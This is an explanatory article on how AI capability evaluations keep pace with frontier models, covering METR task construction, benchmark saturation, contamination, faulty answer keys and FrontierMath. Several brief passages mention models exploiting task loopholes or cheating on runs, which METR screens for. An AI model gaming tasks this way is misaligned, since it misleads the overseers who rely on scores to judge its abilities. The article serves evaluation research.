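# How AI capability evaluation can keep up with frontier models

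## What it means for evaluation to keep pace

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as answer biology questions, find a flaw in a program, or finish a job that takes a person a day. Developers, governments and outside researchers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, released or not. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that models' scores can be compared. As models improve, tasks that once separated strong models from weak ones become easy for all of them, and someone has to build a harder set. MNIST and ImageNet, two collections of images, served researchers for years, but according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the cycle now takes months. Evaluation keeps pace as long as a harder set is ready before the old one stops being useful.

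### One task, from writing to published score

A single task shows why a harder set takes so long to produce. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists among its examples cuda_backtesting, a task from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. The test-taker receives a Python program that tries out trading decisions on past data, and must make it 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of its functions. A skilled person needs about eight hours to do this.

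A task of this kind begins as a document. METR's *Specification*, a guide for task authors, suggests writing down what the task should test, which files and outside resources the test-taker gets, the exact prompt, the steps and which of them are hard, an estimate of human time and cost, and the scoring rubric. The finished task has three parts: instructions, starter files and a scoring function, which is code that computes the mark.

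The first version of a task often has faults. For example, a missing file can make the task impossible, or a loophole can let a model get credit without doing the work. METR's *Quality Assurance* therefore asks for someone other than the author to try the task first. This tester should have a few years of experience in the field and the same resources that the model will have, keep a timed log, and put nothing about the task on the public web. Some faults still get through. When METR overhauled its collection in January 2026, it revised or dropped 68 of the 170 tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and opportunities to cheat.

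A human baseline is the measured performance or working time of people on the same task as the model. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, records their screens and audio, and pays bonuses for success and speed. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baseline attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's 2026 collection, only 5 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

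A language model by itself produces text. To speed up a program, it has to open files, run code, read the error messages and try again. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent, and the software that gives it the tools and lets it make repeated attempts is called a scaffold. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, says that testing agents raises issues that a list of exam questions does not. These include how to design the scaffold and the sealed-off computer environment.

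The tester also has to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an agent that could do the job may fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it may query a website, and the score then understates its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try out scaffolds on a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six independent times on every task in the larger test set. In cuda_backtesting, a run counts as a success if it reaches the target the human was aiming for. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to look for runs that cheated, and several reviewers settle the doubtful ones. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a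 day, but machines break and tasks need fixing, so the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR then combines the results into a single published figure, the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

METR keeps most of the tasks themselves secret. A held-out set is a group of test items kept secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Held-out sets are meant to prevent contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, which can let a model score well from memory rather than skill. Kapoor and colleagues write that items from prominent benchmarks often leak, word for word or in paraphrase. Governments use held-out sets too. Defense One (2026) reported that the US standards agency NIST runs a voluntary programme that gives models "blind"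 data to work on, at first in image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Keeping a test secret does not help once its tasks are too easy. A test also needs headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest meaningful score. A test without headroom is usually called saturated. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that models of very different ability can all score 0% or all score 100% on the same test, so the test can compare them only when their scores fall in between. The highest meaningful score can be below 100%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls a benchmark "already dead" if the best model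 starts at 80%, and advises builders to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%.

### Who tests, and what depends on the results

Developers do a large share of the testing themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, its *System Card* (2026) reported evaluations of the model's abilities in areas including chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. Among non-profits, METR concentrates on long tasks for agents, while Epoch AI builds benchmarks in mathematics and programming and tracks benchmarks built by others. The UK's AI Security Institute developed the open-source testing software that METR now uses. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, drafted guidance in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, as described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark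 Evaluations*. University groups publish many of the benchmarks, and companies such as Artificial Analysis compare models on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the efforts of METR, Epoch AI, the UK institute and the academics as "fragmented and underresourced" relative to the speed of model development.

Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model. Several have written safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help a person with basic training make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with each capability would need. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes how to apply these frameworks with the least effort. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already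 judged safe, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. This inference requires benchmarks that leave room for higher scores, because on a saturated benchmark the two models look equal even if one is far stronger.

Safety decisions are more vulnerable to saturation than most other uses of a score. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a 2026 essay by a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, explains that developers justify a release partly by an upper bound, meaning evidence of what the model cannot do. Testers get this evidence when the model fails a hard task, so if it passes every task they have none, however carefully they worked.

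Governments and forecasters rely on the same numbers. Kapoor and colleagues observe that decisions on funding, regulation and safety spending increasingly depend on them, and that METR's graph of time horizons is now commonly cited as evidence of rapid progress. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that in July 2026 models were exceeding what tests of their hacking skills could measure, just as a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards approached.

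### A race between two durations

Whether evaluation keeps pace depends on how long a test stays informative and how long its successor takes to build. Consider a hypothetical team that needs 9 months to build a test and starts on the next one the day it publishes the last. If each test stays informative for 12 months after publication, the successor is ready 3 months before the old test stops being informative, so the team always has a usable test. If models start improving faster and each test stays informative for only 6 months, the team has no informative test for the last 3 months of every 9-month cycle, and so cannot measure frontier capabilities a third of the time. Whenever a test takes longer to build than it stays informative, the gap in each cycle is the difference between the two.

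A modest speed-up is enough to cause this. If a team sets a test's difficulty at the start of 9 months of construction and wants the test to last 12 months after that, it has to make the test hard enough for 21 months of expected progress. If models improve 40% faster than expected, they make that progress in 15 months, so the finished test lasts 6 months instead of 12. If they improve twice as fast as expected, it lasts six weeks.

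Actual build times and lifetimes seem to be of this order, though no one quoted here has measured them carefully. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a 2026 podcast with two of the group's benchmark builders, the host estimates that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two, and that building one could plausibly take six months. Kapoor and colleagues list five prominent benchmarks that all received successors within two years. Estimates differ even for a single benchmark. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted two years according to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, but according to the METR staff member's essay it saturated barely a year after early 2024.

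Meanwhile, benchmarks tend to take longer to build. In about five years, mathematics tests moved from grade-school problems to research questions that take experts days. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds that each generation of tests took more specialised knowledge to write and more effort to check, and saturated faster. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a hard question needs an author at the forefront of a field who can also guess what will still be difficult for models that have mastered nearly everything else. If benchmarks keep taking longer to build and saturating faster, the gap between their building time and their useful lifetime will widen.

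Benchmark builders at Epoch AI are less pessimistic. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the programming benchmark MirrorCode, guesses when pressed that AI tools double the speed of his own work, and thinks more engineers would have helped a lot. In the hypothetical case, a building time of 4.5 months would close the gap, as would a second team working half a cycle behind the first, at twice the cost. But not every stage speeds up. For Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, the bottleneck is coming up with the problems, which AI does not yet do well, and Burnham reviews every problem himself.

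MirrorCode is a fair test of this optimism. Its tasks ask an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code, so the builders can raise the difficulty by choosing a bigger program. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. About two weeks after its launch in June 2026, the best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The builders had underestimated how quickly models would improve, but they still published a benchmark with headroom because they could add harder tasks.

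Burnham adds that even a test saturated on the day of its release is worth having, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. This seems right for someone tracking progress, but such a test does not help a developer who needs evidence that a model cannot do something.

### Three ways of falling behind

The invented team falls behind because no hard enough test exists. Anthropic was in this position in early 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes. The staff said no and may well have been right, but an outsider has less reason to trust a company's survey of its own employees than a record of the model failing a task.

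Evaluators can also fall behind when they have a good test, or a good design for one, but lack the money, staff or time to use it. The METR staff member's essay estimates what it would take to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's collection. Two human baselines per task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. METR knows how to do this, so the obstacles are mostly cost and time.

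In the remaining case, a result exists but outsiders cannot see it. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and a developer can, without telling anyone, run any number of tests on a model it uses internally but has not released. Until that model is released, the developer may know quite precisely how capable its best model is, while the public record shows the capabilities of an older one.

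It is hard for outsiders to tell why a model has no published result. In May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR cites limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps, but the entry would look the same if the tasks were too easy to measure the models, or if METR had a figure and was still checking it. These problems need different remedies. Harder tasks don't help a tester who can't pay for the runs, and a larger budget doesn't help if the developer won't give the tester access to the model.

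## How a fixed benchmark stops telling models apart

The five best models of 2025 scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, according to figures that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The gap between first and fifth place was five questions. A different set of 500 problems would have given slightly different scores. For the difference between two scores this high, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

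Chance matters more near the ceiling because the gaps between models' scores shrink faster than the noise. Suppose one model makes twice as many mistakes as another on 500 questions. If they get 40% and 20% of the questions wrong, the gap is 20 points, or about seven standard errors, which leaves little doubt about which model is better. If they get 2% and 1% wrong, the gap is one point, or only about 1.3 standard errors.

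### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

The questions that the best models still miss are also more likely to be faulty. As models improve, they answer more of the sound questions correctly, so a growing share of their apparent errors comes from wrong answer keys, missing assumptions, or graders that reject correct answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that such faults caused more than half of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks it examined. Benchmark builders seldom fix these faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes answer labels as frozen at release and then copied, mistakes included, into later benchmarks.

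Faulty questions, answer keys and graders can also make a nearly saturated test look far from saturated. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physics faculty and graduate researchers review six physics benchmarks on which frontier models seemed to do poorly. Of 308 apparent errors, the experts attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. On PHYBench, one of the six, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

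Errors in the questions and grader also distorted PHYBench's ranking of models. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After the experts removed faulty questions and replaced the grader, all three scored between 87% and 91%, and GPT-5.6-Sol narrowly led. The original 20-point spread mostly reflected how well the grader handled each model's way of writing formulas.

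The paper's best-known figure needs more careful reading. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewing experts dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. But they reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, and dropping questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not they are faulty. The original 47.3% is about 96 correct answers, which would be 83% of the remaining 116 questions. Faulty questions stayed in if the model happened to match a wrong answer key. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29, dropped one and kept the same grader, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

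### Contamination and training towards the test

Faulty answer keys mostly lower scores, while contamination raises them by different amounts for different models. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

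GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework the task came from. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because, it said, higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to it in training.

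OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Only about 70% are therefore sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. On others, a model would have to guess or remember a requirement that the prompt left out.

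Small models make it easier to study how much exposure to a test raises a model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so their threshold is probably different, and the trend with size suggests it may be lower.

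Evidence from full-sized models is now quite direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, models that have had only their first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions in order, with their answers, including a typo ("examble") from the original. In this way it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

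The researchers then recomputed the scores, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The original ranking is therefore no longer evidence that ERNIE is the strongest, but the new ranking doesn't show that it is the weakest, since it could surely have solved some of the recited problems without reciting the answers. Its recomputed HumanEval score is under 4%.

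A developer can also train a model for a test without using the test items, for example by writing thousands of similar problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". One sign of it is a score that drops when the tasks are changed slightly. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

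*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven models tuned for SWE-bench with the models they came from, to see whether the tuning made them better at anything else. On four other coding benchmarks, the tuned models did worse in 18 comparisons and better in 10. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign of a general gain.

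### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied how often benchmarks stop telling top models apart. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can later separate models again. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, gives the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example in its slides, because models clustered together on it until a new kind of model pulled ahead.

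Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in that gap. For a benchmark with n questions, with scores s written as fractions, the calculation is:

- effective size: m = n^α, with α set to 0.5
- standard error of one score: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/m)
- standard error of the gap: SE = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
- relative gap: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE
- saturation index: exp(−R²)

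The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 "very low", those up to 0.3 "low", up to 0.7 "moderate", up to 0.9 "high", and those from 0.9 upward "very high".

The result depends heavily on the exponent α. With α = 1, the second line is the standard formula. With α = 0.5, a test of 1,000 questions is treated as if it had about 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the standard formula the largest would have such small standard errors that they would almost never look saturated. That concern is reasonable, but statistical theory gives no reason to choose 0.5 in particular.

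If the top five models score between 68% and 74% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, raising α from 0.5 to 1 changes the index from 0.76 ("high") to about 0.0002 ("very low") for the same scores. The standard error of the gap falls from 11.4 points to 2.0, which raises R from 0.53 to 2.96.

Changing α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by √n, so the index of every benchmark falls. Among benchmarks of equal size the order cannot change at all, and among others it changes only when their sizes differ enough. The same recalculation for five benchmarks that the study describes in detail gives these results:

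| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

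All five benchmarks change category, but their order stays the same. Across all 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that only 11 (18.3%) kept their category when α went from 0.5 to 1, while the rank correlation between the two sets of indices was 0.92. They add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, though three of the five above moved further. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but not for counting how many are saturated.

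The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79% and may still have much room to improve.

### What predicts saturation

The study started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, usable leaderboards and regular use, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded 14 properties of each of the final 60, such as age, size, language and whether the answers were public. With α at 0.5, 29 of the 60 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from this count, and a different α would have given a different share.

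Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. The size result is partly built in, because the formula for the index gives a larger test a lower value for the same scores. The age result is more informative, but the difference was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and this trend by itself was not statistically significant. The first figure is perhaps more useful, because it means that about two in five recent benchmarks had already lost much of their ability to tell models apart. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), similarly warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

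How often researchers cited a benchmark made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the benchmark's age. Whether models picked from a list of options or wrote their own answers also made little difference.

Akhtar and colleagues found that public and private benchmarks had similar saturation indices, and their firmest advice is that builders should not rely on hidden test data alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from about 48% to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. The advice is still sound, because keeping a test private does not keep it hard as models improve.

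Differences in age make it hard to compare benchmarks by how people made their data. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated than others, but they were also older. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they averaged 33 months old, against 49 for the others, and the authors attribute most of the advantage to this age gap. Benchmarks written by experts showed less saturation than others of similar age, which is some evidence that expert writing helps, though experts may also have set out to write harder questions. Fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, but they are too new for anyone to say whether it will last.

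### Ranking models and ruling things out

A test that cannot rank models can still be very useful for safety. If three models fail all 50 tasks on a test, and each task is as demanding as a necessary step in building a biological weapon, the test cannot rank them. But it gives the developer good evidence that none of them can do this work reliably, provided the testers drew out their best performance, because a model with even a 6% chance of success on each task would pass at least one about 95% of the time. If the models instead pass 30, 35 and 40 tasks, the test ranks them clearly but no longer provides that reassurance. If they pass 48, 49 and 50, it provides neither a clear ranking nor reassurance.

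The high scores do not prove that the models are dangerous. Completing separate steps is easier than carrying out a whole project, so a model might pass every task and still be unable to carry out the kind of project people fear. The developer no longer knows whether the model is dangerous, and has to decide about release without the evidence that answered this question for earlier models.

Flaws in a test have different consequences when it is used to show that a model lacks an ability. Contamination raises scores, so a failure by a model that may have seen the answers is, if anything, stronger evidence of inability. Faulty answer keys and graders lower scores, which can create false reassurance. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, the reported score for GPT-5.6-Sol was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues derived their own answers for 56 of the 70 problems, used a different grader,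 and got 82.6% before changing any questions. Anyone who took the lower figure as the limit of the model's ability would have badly underestimated it. OpenAI says it audits evaluations because flawed ones can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

In early 2026 a METR staff member argued that upper bounds of this kind were running out. A year earlier, developers could still use benchmark scores to show what their models could not do. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying on its staff survey, and METR was running out of long tasks too. The staff member expected that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. Among the alternatives, trials that measure how much AI helps people do dangerous work take months, and independent assessors with access to company secrets barely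 existed yet. Once a model has a dangerous capability, no test can provide a reassuring upper bound.

Epoch AI's benchmark builders think this kind of pessimism goes too far. Greg Burnham calls it "over-updating" on a sudden jump in ability, noting that GPT-4 and the first reasoning models also made a batch of benchmarks obsolete, after which people found harder ones. His colleague Tom Adamczewski expects spending on tests to rise with the need for them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) accepts that the familiar benchmarks, built from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours, are obsolete. It proposes giving up at least one of these features, or the requirement that humans can do the task at all. In one informal trial, the staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each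 part first appeared. The best models scored about 40%.

This is a good answer for people tracking progress but only a partial one for a safety team. To show that a model cannot do something dangerous, a tester needs it to fail at something the dangerous activity depends on. Trouble with furniture diagrams is weak evidence that a model couldn't design a pathogen or automate AI research. Unsolved research problems, on the other hand, can be too hard for this purpose. Ansari and colleagues set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and as of September 2026 the agents had not fully solved any of them. But a model that fails at problems no physicist has solved could still do whatever a competent professional can, which may be enough to cause harm.

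The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the METR staff member agreed that people could still build harder tests and objected mainly that they would be slow and expensive to make. Neither side has shown that anyone can build tests of the specific abilities that worry safety teams fast enough to maintain a useful upper bound on those abilities.

### When saturation means the task is solved

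A benchmark may stop separating the best models because they have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues, who describe saturation as neutral, draw this conclusion when the test is a valid measure of some ability and the best models score near its true ceiling. The corrected physics benchmarks come close to meeting these conditions. GPT-5.6-Sol averages between 87% and 95% on five of the six, so it is fair to say it can solve most well-posed physics problems with a definite answer.

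A model can score high on a benchmark without mastering the task if the benchmark leaves out something important. SWE-bench Verified accepts a fix if it passes automated tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is good enough to keep. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review such fixes and found that they would not merge many of the ones that had passed. Benchmarks also commonly leave out reliability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* cleaned up older, supposedly saturated benchmarks and found that nearly every model of early 2025 still made real mistakes on nearly every benchmark, including on simple questions. Label errors had hidden those mistakes.

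The remaining errors in physics are similar. On 45 of the 462 corrected questions, GPT-5.6-Sol gave an accepted answer at most once in four attempts. One question required the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead.

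## Questions written by experts, and problems nobody has solved

Correcting those physics benchmarks required people who could work out the right answers. Fewer people can do this as models approach the level of the experts who write tests, so it matters where a test's answers come from. Usually an expert writes a question whose answer they already know. Test builders can also choose a problem that nobody has solved, as long as a computer can check a proposed solution. Research decisions, such as which of two projects to start, often have no known answer and no way to check one. For these, test builders compare models with experts' opinions or with the results experts get.

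### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on tests like MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the collection process in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers asked specialists for questions with one short, unambiguous answer that a web search would not quickly turn up. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate training commented on these, and the organisers and further experts chose 3,000.

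The organisers cut the set to 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. They removed errors that readers had reported for a bounty. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and dropped those whose answers were easy to find.

The best score of early 2025, 8%, shows little about how much models knew at the time, because the organisers had filtered out the questions that similar models could answer. Any such model was bound to score near zero. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would have scored higher than the models used for filtering, so some of the early gains on a test built this way are not real progress.

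Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model rarely matches a wrong key, so a faulty question nearly always passes the filter, while most sound questions don't. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 4% had a wrong key. If all 2,800 of those passed, they would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. The reviewers would then have to catch the errors in subjects so specialised that few people besides the question's author could check the answer. This may help explain why the physicists who later audited the exam's physics questions rejected so many.

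When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 74.2% on the exam. The model had tools, so this score isn't exactly comparable with the 8%, but the exam had clearly lost most of its headroom in 22 months. How much is left depends on how many answers in the answer key are wrong, which nobody knows for the exam as a whole.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) uses the term "noise ceiling" for the limit that faulty questions put on scores. To prepare for it, the Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that it continually corrects. The September 2026 edition also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, presumably serves the same purpose, since a wrong answer is more likely to be the model's fault when the answer key is cleaner. It has not restored much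 headroom. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it when Artificial Analysis tested the model in October 2026.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI and guards it more carefully against leaks. Mathematicians wrote and vetted several hundred original problems, and Epoch AI has published only twelve. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The grader compares this answer with the key.

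When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a small set of exceptionally hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the record on that set as 13% in October 2025. The Decoder then reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put that model's score on Tier 4 at 98%. The writer Benjamin Todd gives the best score on FrontierMath as a whole by that month as 94%.

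Part of the rise came from corrections. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, errors that vetting by expert mathematicians had missed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If a third of the old problems were unanswerable as written, the maximum possible score was about 67%, and 31% was already nearly half of that. Digital Applied (2026) relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, so the errors had mostly distorted how far models were from the maximum score.

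### Problems with no answer to leak

An unsolved problem has no known answer, so its author can't record a wrong one and a model can't have memorised the right one. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and it had 50 of them at the end of July 2026. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

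One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one of this size. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so blind search is hopeless, but a computer can check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* changelog provisionally marks the problem as solved by AI.

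The first AI solution had come in March. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem as a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson made in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. In July, Epoch AI removed a problem about hypergraphs, apparently the same one, because in hindsight it was not notable enough. Epoch AI has removed five problems in all since March because of faults in how they were selected or in their verifiers, so the benchmark still depends on human judgement even without an answer key.

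Credit is also hard to assign. A team that used AI solved a well-known problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by humans. Five weeks later, it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. The label seems to describe fairly how such results come about, but joint results are weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

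Epoch AI doesn't give percentage scores for Open Problems because it retires each problem once someone solves it. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. The highest possible score on the set of 50 was therefore between 30 and 45, and nobody knows which problems are impossible. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated."

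Successes are rare enough that even a large improvement may not show up in the results. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 40 remaining problems and its successor has a 2% chance. With one attempt per problem, the successor would solve none of them about 45% of the time. Thomas Bloom, another board member, expects solutions to come in batches as new models become able to solve new classes of problem, with long quiet periods in between. A quiet year would therefore be weak evidence that progress had stopped.

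### What the 2026 results did to open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a sister benchmark of 68 problems, also chosen by Bloom. All come from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős and were unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with the same limits on money and time, so the benchmark does produce scores. At the launch on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

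Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A low score may therefore reflect trouble formalising a proof as well as trouble with the mathematics.

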